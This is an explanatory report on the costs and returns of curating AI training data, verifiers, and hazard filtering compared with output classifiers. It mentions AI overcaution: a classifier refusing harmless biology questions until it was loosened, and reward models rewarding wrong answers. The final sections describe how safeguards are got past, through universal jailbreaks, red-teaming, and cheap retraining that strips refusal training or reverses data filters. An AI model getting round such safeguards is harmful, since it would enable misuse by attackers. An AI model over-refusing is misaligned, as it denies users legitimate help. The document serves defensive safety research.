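The formula for p(D) comes from research on cybersecurity. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. In one version of their model, spending z dollars divides the probability that an attack succeeds by (αz + 1)^β, where α and β measure how productive the spending is. Setting β = 1 and α = 1/k, and replacing successful attacks with errors, gives the formula for p(D).

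Gordon and Loeb found that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect without the spending. With β = 1, the limit is 25%. Curation spending in the example stays below that limit. When curation is the only protection, the company spends $216,000, about 22% of the $1 million expected loss. At $20 an error, it spends $900,000, which is 9% of $10 million. Beyond the best amount, spending more still lowers risk, but each extra dollar avoids less than a dollar of loss.

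For the limit to hold, the company must care only about the average loss, so that it would not pay extra to avoid a small chance of a very large one. It must also have some security in place already, so that new spending has no start-up cost. A start-up cost of $100,000 on an expected loss of $1 million would raise the share by 10 percentage points. Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses, which AI developers address through threat modelling.

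Whether Gordon and Loeb's limit holds also depends on the shape of the curve. They proved it for two families of curves and left open whether it held more widely. In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) proved it for every curve on which each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) credits Baryshnikov with an independent proof.

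The limit fails for some other curves. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson considered threats that a company can eliminate completely for a finite sum. As spending nears that sum, each dollar removes a growing percentage of the remaining risk, so it can be worth continuing. Willemson constructed cases where the best amount to spend approaches 50% of the expected loss. Relaxing a condition on the smoothness of the curve raises this to almost 100%.

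The best amount to spend on output checks can exceed the 37% limit for a similar reason. If the developer in the example could not improve its data, it should check every output at $2 an error, because this would cost $500,000, or 50% of its expected loss, and avoid $800,000 of harm. Each dollar spent on random checks removes the same number of errors, so the remaining errors fall in a straight line as spending rises, and Lelarge's proof doesn't cover that case. A developer therefore can't use 37% as a ceiling for its whole safety budget.

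Tsoy's working paper *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives some reason to think the curve suits AI, because it reaches the same mathematical form by a different route. Tsoy draws on learning theory and on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training data grows, and assumes that adding safety data reduces the cost of safety accidents in the same way. His model covers relatively minor errors and leaves out catastrophes. The paper supports the curve's general shape but not the choice of β = 1, which makes the arithmetic easy and may be too optimistic.

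That choice can change how the plans rank. With β = 0.5, spending $100,000 on curation cuts the error rate by 29% instead of half. At $2 an error, curation alone then costs about $777,000 in total, while checking everything costs $700,000, which reverses their earlier order. Checking the riskiest tenth is still the cheapest, at about $517,000. A developer would need to measure its own curve before relying on the formula for D, for example by training small models on data cleaned to different standards.

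In Gordon and Loeb's other family of curves, very weak systems are extremely expensive to protect. In one example, with a potential loss of $400,000, a company should spend nothing if the chance of a successful attack is below about 10% or above about 70%. Similarly, the subjects on which a model makes the most mistakes are not necessarily the best ones to clean up, because the benefit depends on how many of those mistakes the money would remove.

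### When one kind of spending replaces the other, and when it helps

Two kinds of spending are substitutes if more of one lowers the return on the other, and complements if it raises that return. In the cost model, curation and checks are substitutes. If each error causes $2 of harm, the first dollar of curation avoids $10 of harm when the developer checks nothing, but only $2 when it checks everything, because the checks would have caught most of the same errors. Curation also reduces how much a check saves.

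Tsoy finds the same relation between companies. In his model, an AI provider and the businesses that use its model can all pay for safety data. Each business has a target level of protection and buys only what the provider hasn't already supplied. If a business wants the equivalent of 1,000 useful examples and the provider's data is worth 400 of them, it buys 600, or 300 if the provider's contribution rises to 700. But all of this spending is on training, so the result doesn't establish how training and output checks interact.

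The cost model may even understate how far curation replaces checks. It multiplies the share of errors left by curation by the share that gets past the checks. Lelarge combines protections in the same way, on the assumption that they work independently. But curation may first remove the obvious errors, such as a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten, which are also the easiest for a checker to catch. The remaining errors would then be harder to catch, so q would fall as D rises.

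Other effects make the two kinds of spending complements. The most direct is that a developer can train on the errors its checks find. If each error found is worth r dollars as training material, a check is worth its price when p q(L + r) exceeds c. In the example with $216,000 of curation and $2 an error, checks were not worth their price, but they would be if r were more than about $1.95. This is much less than the roughly $30 it would cost to have two physicians approve a single training item at the rates used earlier.

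That doesn't justify checking everything. For most training, a caught error is useful only once someone supplies the correct answer. Caught errors also become less valuable as they start to repeat. Checking a random sample of 100,000 outputs would cost $5,000 and find about 1,265 errors, or roughly $4 for each. Checking all 10 million would find about 126,000, many of them probably variations on the same few mistakes. A developer that checks mainly to improve its training data should therefore stop much earlier than one that checks to protect users. It also has to divide any human labels among different tasks, which raises the same question of marginal returns.

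Training may not require the best verifiers. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a working paper, compares inexpensive verifiers used in post-training with strong models such as Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, and finds that training tolerates many of the cheaper verifiers' mistakes. One of its rules is to pick the cheapest verifier that is at least 80% accurate. In the paper's tests, the strong verifiers used 2.7 times as many calls per task and about three to four times as many tokens as the two cheaper ones chosen for training. The finding doesn't carry over to live answers. Training combines thousands of grades, so scattered mistakes can partly cancel out, but a mistake on a live answer reaches the person who asked.

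Better data can also make a model more capable, a benefit that the cost model leaves out. The developer should then spend more on curation than the formula for D gives. The developer may also need to check more outputs, because a more capable model may be used where each mistake causes a larger loss, even if it makes fewer mistakes. If a medical model becomes good enough that doctors start using it for prescriptions, for example, the loss from each error might rise from $2 to $20. At the earlier example's error rate of 1.6%, a check would then save about 25 cents instead of 2.5.

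Errors in the training data can also weaken checking if the verifier learned from the same data as the model. If both learned the same false dosing rule, the verifier will approve the model's wrong answer. Suppose 30% of errors come from such shared mistakes, and the verifier catches none of them but still catches 80% of the others. It then catches 56% of all errors instead of 80%. At $20 an error, the total cost of checking everything rises from $1.29 million to $1.73 million, and the saving over curation alone falls from about $606,000 to $173,000.

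Correcting the shared data would improve both the model and the verifier, so in this case curation raises the return on checks. The developer could also use a verifier that relies on different sources, as the NYU Langone researchers did when they screened answers against a biomedical knowledge graph. This helps only with errors that the other sources don't repeat.

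## What does money spent on better training data buy?

Developers buy several kinds of data curation at very different prices, although the cost model in the previous section treated curation as a single activity with smoothly diminishing returns. A program can grade a model's attempt at a question for less than a hundredth of a cent, while having two physicians approve one training item costs about $30 at the rates used earlier. Some of this spending improves the finished model, and some mainly makes training cheaper. The methods below are all meant to improve quality. Removing dangerous material has a different purpose and different costs.

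### Cleaning and mixing bulk text

Developers usually begin with deduplication, so that they don't pay to train on the same text many times. A program finds exact copies by comparing texts directly. To find near-copies, it converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, then groups similar texts and keeps one from each group. Developers then use a quality classifier, a small model trained on rated examples, to score documents by, for instance, their educational value, and discard those that score below a chosen cut-off. Finally, they decide how much of the training text should come from each source, such as web pages, computer code or scientific papers.

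*MobileLLM-R1* (Zhao, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports the cost of each step for a family of small language models from Meta. The largest has 950 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team started with open datasets that other groups had already collected and cleaned. From each dataset, they selected documents with high educational scores, asked a language model which of these would help to test reasoning, and kept the top 10%. Removing duplicates left about 10,000 examples per dataset. The team used these small sets both as samples of the datasets and to test the model's skill in code, mathematics and general knowledge.

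To see what each source contributed, the team trained one model on all the sources and each of the others with one source left out. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, hurt all three skills the most. StarCoder, a collection of code, helped with mathematics more than a mathematics collection helped with code.

The most expensive step was computing influence scores. An influence score estimates how much training on one example would improve the model's predictions on a test set. The team averaged the scores for each source and set its share of the training text in proportion. For example, three sources with average scores of 3, 2 and 1 would supply 50%, 33% and 17% of the text. In a shorter stage after the main pretraining, the team discarded every example with a score of zero or less, trained on the rest and computed the scores again. After two rounds, most of the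 remaining examples scored zero or less, so further training on them would have improved the model little.

| Step | Processor-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Quality classifiers, model scoring and deduplication | 200 | $400 |
| Trial runs with one source left out | 400 | $800 |
| Influence scores for pretraining | 5,100 | $10,200 |
| Influence scores for the later stage | 1,100 | $2,200 |
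| All curation | 6,800 | $13,600 |
| Training the model | 38,600 | $77,200 |

On these figures, curation took about 15% of the computing. The share may be nearer 13%, because the paper's training schedule implies about 7,900 processor-hours of post-training, while its cost summary lists only 600. Neither percentage includes salaries or the cost of making the open datasets.

MobileLLM-R1, which has 950 million parameters, scored 15.5 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students. OLMo-2, a larger model whose developers also published their training data, scored 0.6. Most of that advantage probably came from post-training. On MATH, another test, the finished models scored 74.0 and 19.2, but when Zhao and colleagues trained both on the same reasoning examples, the scores were 57.8 and 53.0. This gap of about five points is a better guide to the effect of curating data before post-training,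 though it also reflects other differences between the models, such as MobileLLM-R1's use of a larger model as a teacher.

Zhao and colleagues also report that MobileLLM-R1 matched or beat Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on several reasoning tests with 11.7% as much pretraining text (4.2 trillion tokens against 36 trillion). The reduction in computing was smaller, because MobileLLM-R1 has about 60% more parameters and so needs more computing per token. If computing is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, a common approximation, MobileLLM-R1 needed about 19% as much as Qwen. It did better than Qwen at coding but scored 67.5 against Qwen's 79.2 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, even though the team had included GSM8K's practice questions in the training text.

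### A better model, or the same model sooner

Comparing models at a single training budget can make curation look more valuable than it is. Suppose one model reaches a certain score after 60 billion tokens of curated text, and another needs 100 billion tokens of uncurated text to reach the same score. If training stops at 60 billion tokens for both, the model trained on curated text scores higher, but the other might have caught up with more training.

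The working paper *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) names the two possibilities. Let E(n) be the error of a model trained on n examples, measured on the target, the material on which the developer will judge it. Curation provides acceleration if the model reaches a given error with a smaller n, and advancement if it lowers the limit that E(n) approaches as n grows.

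Wang and colleagues argue that curation can produce advancement only if the uncurated data's distribution differs from the target's. If the two distributions are the same, training on unlimited uncurated data finds the parameters with the lowest possible error on the target, which another selection of data can match but not beat. This argument assumes that training always finds the best parameters. No developer has unlimited data, so curation can still produce acceleration.

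The researchers tested the idea by training models with 160 million parameters on SlimPajama, a public collection with seven sources. They compared a baseline that gave every source an equal share with mixes from five published methods meant to improve on it. The table gives the models' perplexity on the target, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Relation between training data and target | Equal shares | Five optimised mixes |
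|---|---|---|
| No gap | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 |
| Target is a source missing from the training data | 49.19 | 40.17 to 41.08 |
| Small sources run out and repeat | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 |

Without a gap, one method led equal shares by 3.5 points partway through training, but the lead had disappeared by the end. With a gap, every method finished ahead of equal shares. The pattern held in models with 1.1 billion parameters. The only optimised mix tested at that size improved perplexity by 0.11 points without a gap and by 5.31 points when the target was a missing source.

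Choosing individual documents gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mathematical web pages. When the target was more pages of the same kind, training on all the text averaged 17.2 across eight benchmarks. Training on a random 60% averaged 16.4, and five selection methods that also kept 60% scored between 14.3 and 17.5. When the target was instead a blend of two mathematics training sets, two methods that compared each document with examples of the target scored 27.1 and 31.3, while the three that did not use the target scored below 15. A developer therefore needs to know what the model is for before adopting a sophisticated filter.

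The "uncurated" baselines used SlimPajama, which was already cleaned and deduplicated, so the experiments measure the benefit of further curation. They aren't evidence that a developer could do equally well by training on raw web pages full of spam, because spam differs from what users want.

Wang and colleagues also propose a way to look for a gap before paying for curation. The developer trains a baseline model and compares its loss, or prediction error, on the target with its loss on its own training data. Some text is harder for any model to predict, so a reference model that never saw the training data provides a correction. With one source and one target, the formula is

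Δ = |(target loss − training loss) − (reference model's target loss − its training loss)|

If the baseline's losses are 2.5 and 2.0, and the reference model's are 2.9 and 2.6, then Δ is 0.2. A value well above what chance would produce suggests that curation could improve the final model. Values aren't comparable between set-ups. In the mixing experiments, 0.076 counted as no gap, while 0.069 went with a gain of 10.4 points in selecting documents. A value near zero doesn't prove there is no gap, because two different kinds of text can happen to have similar losses.

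When curation only speeds up training, the developer can directly compare the hours it takes with the training hours it saves. MobileLLM-R1's reported figures are 6,800 hours for curation and 38,600 for training, a total of 45,400. If speed were the only benefit, this curation would be worthwhile only if training without it would have taken more than 45,400 hours, so it would have to cut training time by at least 15%. For a training run ten times as long, the same curation would have to cut training time by only 1.7%. Large developers can therefore justify elaborate curation for a small gain in speed, provided that the hours spent on curation don't grow with the model.

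### How strict should a filter be?

Discarding more text raises the average quality of what remains but leaves less of it. Wang and colleagues studied this trade-off in a simplified mathematical model, where a filter removes examples whose labels conflict with the target and favours the most informative ones. Without a gap, no filter beat keeping everything. With a gap, accuracy rose as the filter became stricter, then fell once too few examples remained. When the supply of data was unlimited, accuracy levelled off instead of falling. A developer with a larger pool of text can therefore use a stricter filter.

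Their results on mathematical web pages match the no-gap case. Prediction error was lowest when they kept all the text and generally rose as they reduced the share they kept towards 60%.

A strict filter can work less well with more computing if the pool of text stays the same size. Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. A training run of 1 trillion tokens would use the remaining text once, but a run of 10 trillion would use it ten times. In the experiment where small sources ran out, the model fitted the repeated text too closely, and the optimised mixes did better by using those sources less. This suggests that a cut-off chosen in a short trial run may be too strict for the full one.

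How much repetition is too much depends on the data and the model. Zhao and colleagues drew 23% of a 2-trillion-token training phase from a mathematics collection of 12.6 billion tokens. Their model trained on that collection about 37 times and still became good at mathematics, although they didn't test whether fewer repetitions would have worked better.

### Paying people to label answers

Much post-training data consists of preference pairs, each with two answers to the same question and a label showing which is better. Developers use these pairs to train either a language model directly or a reward model, an automated verifier that scores new answers.

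For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million after curation. Annotators first checked a small set of labels by hand. The team then trained a reward model, found the pairs it judged wrongly and searched the pool for similar ones. Language models labelled these pairs, with up to eight similar human-checked examples in the prompt. After eight rounds, the team processed the remaining millions automatically, keeping labels that agreed with both a reward model trained only on human-checked pairs and at least one other automated judge.

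An early version of the dataset had 16 million pairs. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on only 290,000 of them (1.8%), beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. By contrast, adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the starting set produced almost no improvement.

The reported price of $0.10 to $0.70 a pair applies only to the pairs that people labelled, not to all 290,000. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 78,000 to 117,000 labels. At the reported prices, those would cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Some of the researchers labelled pairs without pay, and the estimate leaves out the cost of running language models over the rest of the pool. At the same pace, labelling all 290,000 pairs by hand would have taken two to three years.

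Liu and colleagues also tested how much the human work added. In a single round of curation, filtering with language models alone raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Giving the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points more than using them alone. A modest number of human labels can therefore improve a much larger number of automatic ones.

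The gain also depended on the annotators' instructions and tools. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. Notes on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, which added search engines and language models for checking facts, raised it to 3.2. The paper doesn't price these methods separately, but the full procedure would have bought slightly more improvement per dollar even if it cost $0.70 a label and the simplest method cost $0.10.

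All these scores measure how well a reward model picks the best of several answers. A language model trained with that reward model may improve by more or less than expected from the scores.

### Human and synthetic data at the same price

Liu and colleagues found little benefit from language models working alone, but they started with a reward model already trained on a good dataset. In the working paper *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) asked what a developer should buy when starting with almost nothing. They trained three open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to give helpful answers and to summarise text. In each run, they spent a fixed budget on either human or synthetic preference pairs.

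A human pair costs an estimated $1.30, based on crowdworker costs from a 2022 project. The synthetic pairs cost about 1 cent each for helpfulness and 2 cents for summaries. A budget of $400 bought 307 human pairs or about 39,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

Nearly all the money for synthetic data went to checking. Generating the helpfulness conversations cost $15.56, while having a language model judge which answer was better cost $1,052.67, because the team took 32 votes on every pair. A single vote would have cost about 0.05 cents per pair. About 8% of votes disagreed with the majority, so labels based on one vote would have been less reliable, but the team didn't test whether that would have mattered.

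Another language model compared each trained model's answers with reference answers, and the win rate was how often it preferred the trained model's. Models trained on $200 to $400 of synthetic data had high win rates. Spending more than that improved results little and sometimes made them worse. When the budget rose from $400 to $1,000, one model's win rate for helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. A developer could check for unfinished answers during training at little expense.

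Human data did little for helpfulness at budgets up to $1,000. At $13,000, it beat the best synthetic result in two of the three models. Banerjee and colleagues describe this budget as roughly two orders of magnitude (100 times) larger than $200 to $400, but it is 33 to 65 times as large. They tested no helpfulness budgets between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up at a much smaller budget.

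For summaries, human data didn't catch up at any budget tested. One model's win rate fell from 41% to 20% after the first $300 of human data, returned to 42% at $7,800 and reached only 53% at $15,600. This is a practical example of the increasing returns described earlier.

The evidence on summaries is also weaker. Two of the researchers judged 50 pairs of summaries and agreed with each other only 60% of the time, compared with 80% for helpfulness. The automated judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other, but a win rate is a poorer measure of how useful the summaries are if people barely agree on which is better. A language model judge may also favour models trained on other language models' preferences.

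The budget at which human data catches up with synthetic data depends heavily on the price of labour. Banerjee and colleagues tried prices between $1.00 and $1.60 a pair and found the same pattern. But at the prices Liu and colleagues paid, 10,000 pairs would cost $1,000 to $7,000 instead of $13,000. At $30 each, the earlier estimate for two physicians' approval, they would cost $300,000. A developer of a medical model therefore has a much stronger reason to start with synthetic data, although it also has more to lose if that data contains errors.

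Paying for human labels doesn't guarantee good ones. One of the human datasets used Reddit comment scores as a measure of preference, and models trained on it did worse than untrained models. In another, annotators compared answers under explicit guidelines, and models trained on that dataset improved steadily as the budget grew.

Splitting the money between human and synthetic data didn't help either. On a summarisation task with a $13,000 budget, one model's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data, but only 52% to 56% with mixtures. Synthetic pairs are so cheap that they outnumbered human pairs by about 3.5 to 1 even when the team spent 95% of the budget on human data. At 99%, human pairs were in the majority, but the mixture still did worse than either kind of data alone. The team simply combined the two kinds of data, whereas Liu and colleagues used human labels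 to find a model's weak spots and guide automatic labelling. These results suggest that human labels are more useful for improving synthetic data than as an addition to it.

### Paying for graded attempts

In reinforcement learning, a developer pays for grades on the model's attempts rather than for examples. Grading continues throughout training, so the choice of verifier can matter a lot.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports experiments on medical, legal and financial questions, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. The verifiers marked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. The researchers screened 52 verifiers and chose 12 for training. They used three expensive models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, only to judge the verifiers and the finished models. The table gives the price of grading medical answers and the total for about 96,000 attempts,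 roughly the number in one training run.

| Verifier | Price per 1,000 answers | Price per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | $12,800 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | $9,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 |
| GPT oss 20B | $0.08 | $8 |

Most of the saving comes from lower prices per token. Claude Opus 4.6 used about four times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much.

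The experiments don't establish how accurate a verifier has to be. The researchers applied the rule mentioned earlier, to choose the cheapest verifier with at least 80% accuracy, after the training runs. It saved an estimated 99.7% of the grading cost, and the resulting models scored an average of 2.7 points below the best ones in the experiment. But on the full medical test, the gap was 6.2 points, and the model gained less than half of the available improvement. Always using Gemma 4 26B saved 98.8% and left an average gap of 1 point, but the researchers chose that verifier because they had already seen how well it performed.

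Very poor verifiers damaged some models, but two verifiers with similar accuracy could have opposite effects. On the hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 score of about 0.76 when compared with the expensive models. Training with Gemma produced one of the best results, while training with Qwen left the model worse than before.

Part of the difference may arise because this kind of training compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same question. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread. Suppose three answers deserve 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a verifier gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Every grade is 0.1 too low, but the model learns exactly what it would have learned from the correct grades. A verifier that grades most answers correctly but overrates one bad answer can do more harm.

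The cheapest verifier can also save too little money to justify the worse results. Training with GPT oss 20B as the verifier led to a score of 0.37 on the full medical test, compared with 0.45 for Gemma 4 26B. At the prices in the table, choosing GPT oss 20B would save a developer about $35 a run.

When training a small model, money may be better spent on worked solutions than on grading the model's own answers. Zhao and colleagues tried both with their 950-million-parameter model. Reinforcement learning, which relies on grading, brought its score on GSM8K to 57.0, while training on larger models' worked solutions brought it to 74.0, or 67.5 according to another table in the paper. The comparison wasn't at equal cost, because the reinforcement learning lasted only 100 steps and the worked solutions numbered in the millions.

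The case for cheap verifiers has gaps. The researchers never trained a model with Claude Opus 4.6 or the other two expensive judges, so nobody knows whether those would have produced better results. A cheap verifier also saves money only on grading, and a developer still has to pay to generate the attempts and update the model. Most comparisons rest on a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

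Larger models and longer training could make a verifier's mistakes more harmful, because the model has more opportunity to learn what the verifier wrongly rewards. The paper cites earlier coding experiments in which randomly reversing up to 20% of test results lowered performance by only about 1 point. Unlike random mistakes, consistent ones don't cancel out. If a medical verifier always misses the same dangerous drug interaction, training will keep rewarding answers that leave it out.

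## When is it cheaper to remove dangerous material from training data than to guard against it later?

Good training data can also teach a model dangerous skills, such as how to make a virus more infectious. Hazard filtering removes this material before training starts. Alternatively, the developer can leave it in and add safeguards later. Refusal training, a form of post-training, teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. An output classifier is an automated verifier that blocks dangerous answers.

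If a developer hosts the model on its own computers, output classifiers are now cheap enough to be a practical alternative to filtering the training data. If it releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, users can remove safeguards added later, so the choice depends mainly on how hard the filtering is to undo.

### The "Deep Ignorance" filter

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They measured the effect by asking the models questions about related but fairly harmless biology.

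The team first had a language model extract technical terms from thousands of papers on hazardous subjects, then searched every training document for those terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this search and went straight into the training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then sorted the remaining 8% into texts that were hazardous and texts that merely used the same vocabulary. The keyword search takes very little compute, and it spared the team from running the more compute-intensive classifier on most of the documents.

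The team also tried removing everything that the keyword search flagged, without using the classifier to check it. For some models, the team used one filter on the first 500 billion tokens and another on the last 50 billion, which contained more specialised text.

| Filter | Hazard questions, four answers shown together | Hazard questions, each answer scored separately | General tests | Added computing |
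|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 56.05% | None |
| Keywords only | 35.37% | 24.44% | 55.53% | Under 0.61% |
| Keywords only, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 33.99% | 26.77% | 57.88% | 0.61% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.25% | 25.74% | 57.37% | 0.83% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the hazard questions. The filtered models scored about the same when they couldn't compare the answer choices, and somewhat higher when they could. Their higher general scores come mostly from a single reading test, so those scores are weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

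The percentages for added computing are the arithmetic operations used for filtering as a share of those used for training. About 70% of the full filter's operations went into setup, mainly having a large language model produce and label examples. A developer could reuse much of that work for its next model.

Filtering looks like a larger addition to training when measured in processor time. The full run used 80 H100 processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours. At the 25% utilisation used in an earlier example, training one model would take about 35,000 processor-hours, so filtering would add about 8%. Keyword searches don't need H100s, so a developer could probably save much of the H100 time by running them on cheaper machines.

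O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding deliberately false biology documents, hoping to make the missing knowledge harder to restore. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the hazard scores.

Filtering seems to work for specialised knowledge, which a model gets from a small part of its training text. It works less well for behaviour such as writing insults, which requires no rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from an earlier project that had filtered out toxic text, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain for harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. The "Deep Ignorance" models were weaker than other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions can't show how much a filter would hinder a real attacker.

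### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Hazardous passages often appear in otherwise useful documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either replaced them with a blank marker or left them readable but didn't train the model to predict them.

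With replacement, the largest model, at 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the computing power. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but had no noticeable effect on subjects less related to medicine.

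Filtering also worked better as models grew, and it required less compute relative to training. A classifier uses about two operations per parameter to process each token, and training a model uses about six. Running Rathi and Radford's 224-million-parameter classifier would add several per cent to the compute needed to train their largest model, but only about 0.1% for a model with 100 billion parameters.

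The classifier has to be accurate, though. When the researchers corrupted some of its labels, even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter cut-off can compensate, but it removes more of the useful text.

Filtering can also affect how well refusal training works. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model with medical tokens replaced refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and rarely refused ordinary requests. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. This gives developers who plan to use both safeguards another reason to filter tokens.

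### What output classifiers cost

Output classifiers have become much cheaper since Anthropic published its first version. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes these as refusals of harmless questions.

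*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the newer, two-stage system. The first classifier needs very little extra computation because it reuses calculations the model already makes while writing an answer. It flags about 5.5% of traffic, and only those exchanges go to a larger classifier for a second check. The researchers ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, and some of those refusals would have been correct, so the false-refusal rate was lower. At 0.05%, a service that answers 100 million queries a year would instead refuse 50,000 of them.

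The new system uses 3.5% as much computing power as the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation still added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model, the new one adds about 0.83%. This is only an estimate, because the two systems protected different models.

Building and testing the classifiers adds a fixed cost. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the new system, which would cost about $208,000 at the illustrative $120 an hour used earlier for physicians. They found one attack that drew detailed answers to most of the eight dangerous test questions, but none that worked on all eight. Paid testers had also found no attack that worked on every question against a previous version, but experts outside the testing programme found universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that consistently get past the safeguards across a subject. A good test result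 is therefore limited evidence of what a more skilled attacker could do.

### When the costs are equal

The full "Deep Ignorance" filter runs once and takes about 0.83% of the computing used to train the model. The new output classifiers take, coincidentally, about the same percentage of the computing used to serve the model, for as long as it is in use. On these figures, filtering takes less computing than the classifiers when serving the model takes more than training it did.

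Suppose a developer spends $50 million on a training run and $200 million on serving the model. Excluding fixed costs, the filter would cost $415,000 and the new classifiers $1.66 million. The 2025 classifiers would have cost $47.4 million. If serving cost only $20 million, the new classifiers would cost $166,000, less than the filter. If filtering took 8% of the training budget, as the processor-hours suggest, the filter would be cheaper than the new classifiers only if serving cost more than about ten times as much as training.

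At these prices, the loss of useful knowledge can matter more than the cost of computing. Suppose a service answers 100 million questions a year, and one in 200 is a legitimate question that requires material the filter removed. If each worse answer costs the user 50 cents, the annual loss is $250,000. Refusals by the classifiers would cost users $50,000 a year if every refusal were wrong and cost the user $1.

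Classifiers can also block access to a lot of useful knowledge in a particular field. According to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*, researchers complained that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wouldn't answer harmless biology questions. Its classifiers passed these questions to a weaker model, Opus 5. Anthropic consulted experts, rewrote the biology classifier's rules and updated its training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that these changes cut biology blocks by about 85%. Questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The average refusal rate across all traffic would be a poor measure of how such a classifier affects biologists.

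Anthropic made these changes after releasing the model. A developer that had removed too much biology from the training data would have needed to train the model further to restore that knowledge.

### What survives a download

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the output classifier. Refusal training is harder to remove because it changes the model itself, but O'Brien and colleagues report that retraining for several hundred steps or fewer consistently undoes existing safeguards of this kind.

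Users can even remove such safeguards by accident. Circuit breaking, a method applied after training, disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. It quickly stopped working when the team retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles, but the same retraining didn't restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining, which may explain the difference. Circuit breaking leaves much of the dangerous knowledge in place, whereas a filtered model never acquired it.

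The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of deliberate retraining on hazardous subjects, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found less encouraging results for models that learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as other language models learn from text. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some of them on data with viral proteins removed. The largest filtered model was clearly worse than its unfiltered counterpart at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but about as good on other proteins. Retraining on the missing kinds of protein almost entirely restored the lost abilities. For the largest model, this took at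 most 20 processor-hours and cost $47 to $79.

The two studies' computing figures are closer than their conclusions suggest. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the retraining in "Deep Ignorance" took about 13 × 10¹⁸ operations, compared with 14 to 24 × 10¹⁸ for the largest protein model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one "Deep Ignorance" retraining run costs about $50, and they treat that run as enough to reverse the filter. O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resistant up to that point, so a full reversal may cost more. They also compared the filter with much weaker safeguards, while Maiwald and colleagues asked what an attacker could afford.

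The main difference is how easy it is to obtain the data needed for retraining. Most of the relevant protein sequences are already public, and Maiwald and colleagues leave out the cost of finding and preparing them. Good text on dangerous skills is harder to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues report that a set of research datasets and tests on hazardous subjects cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. A filter therefore gives much better protection when the material it removes is scarce.

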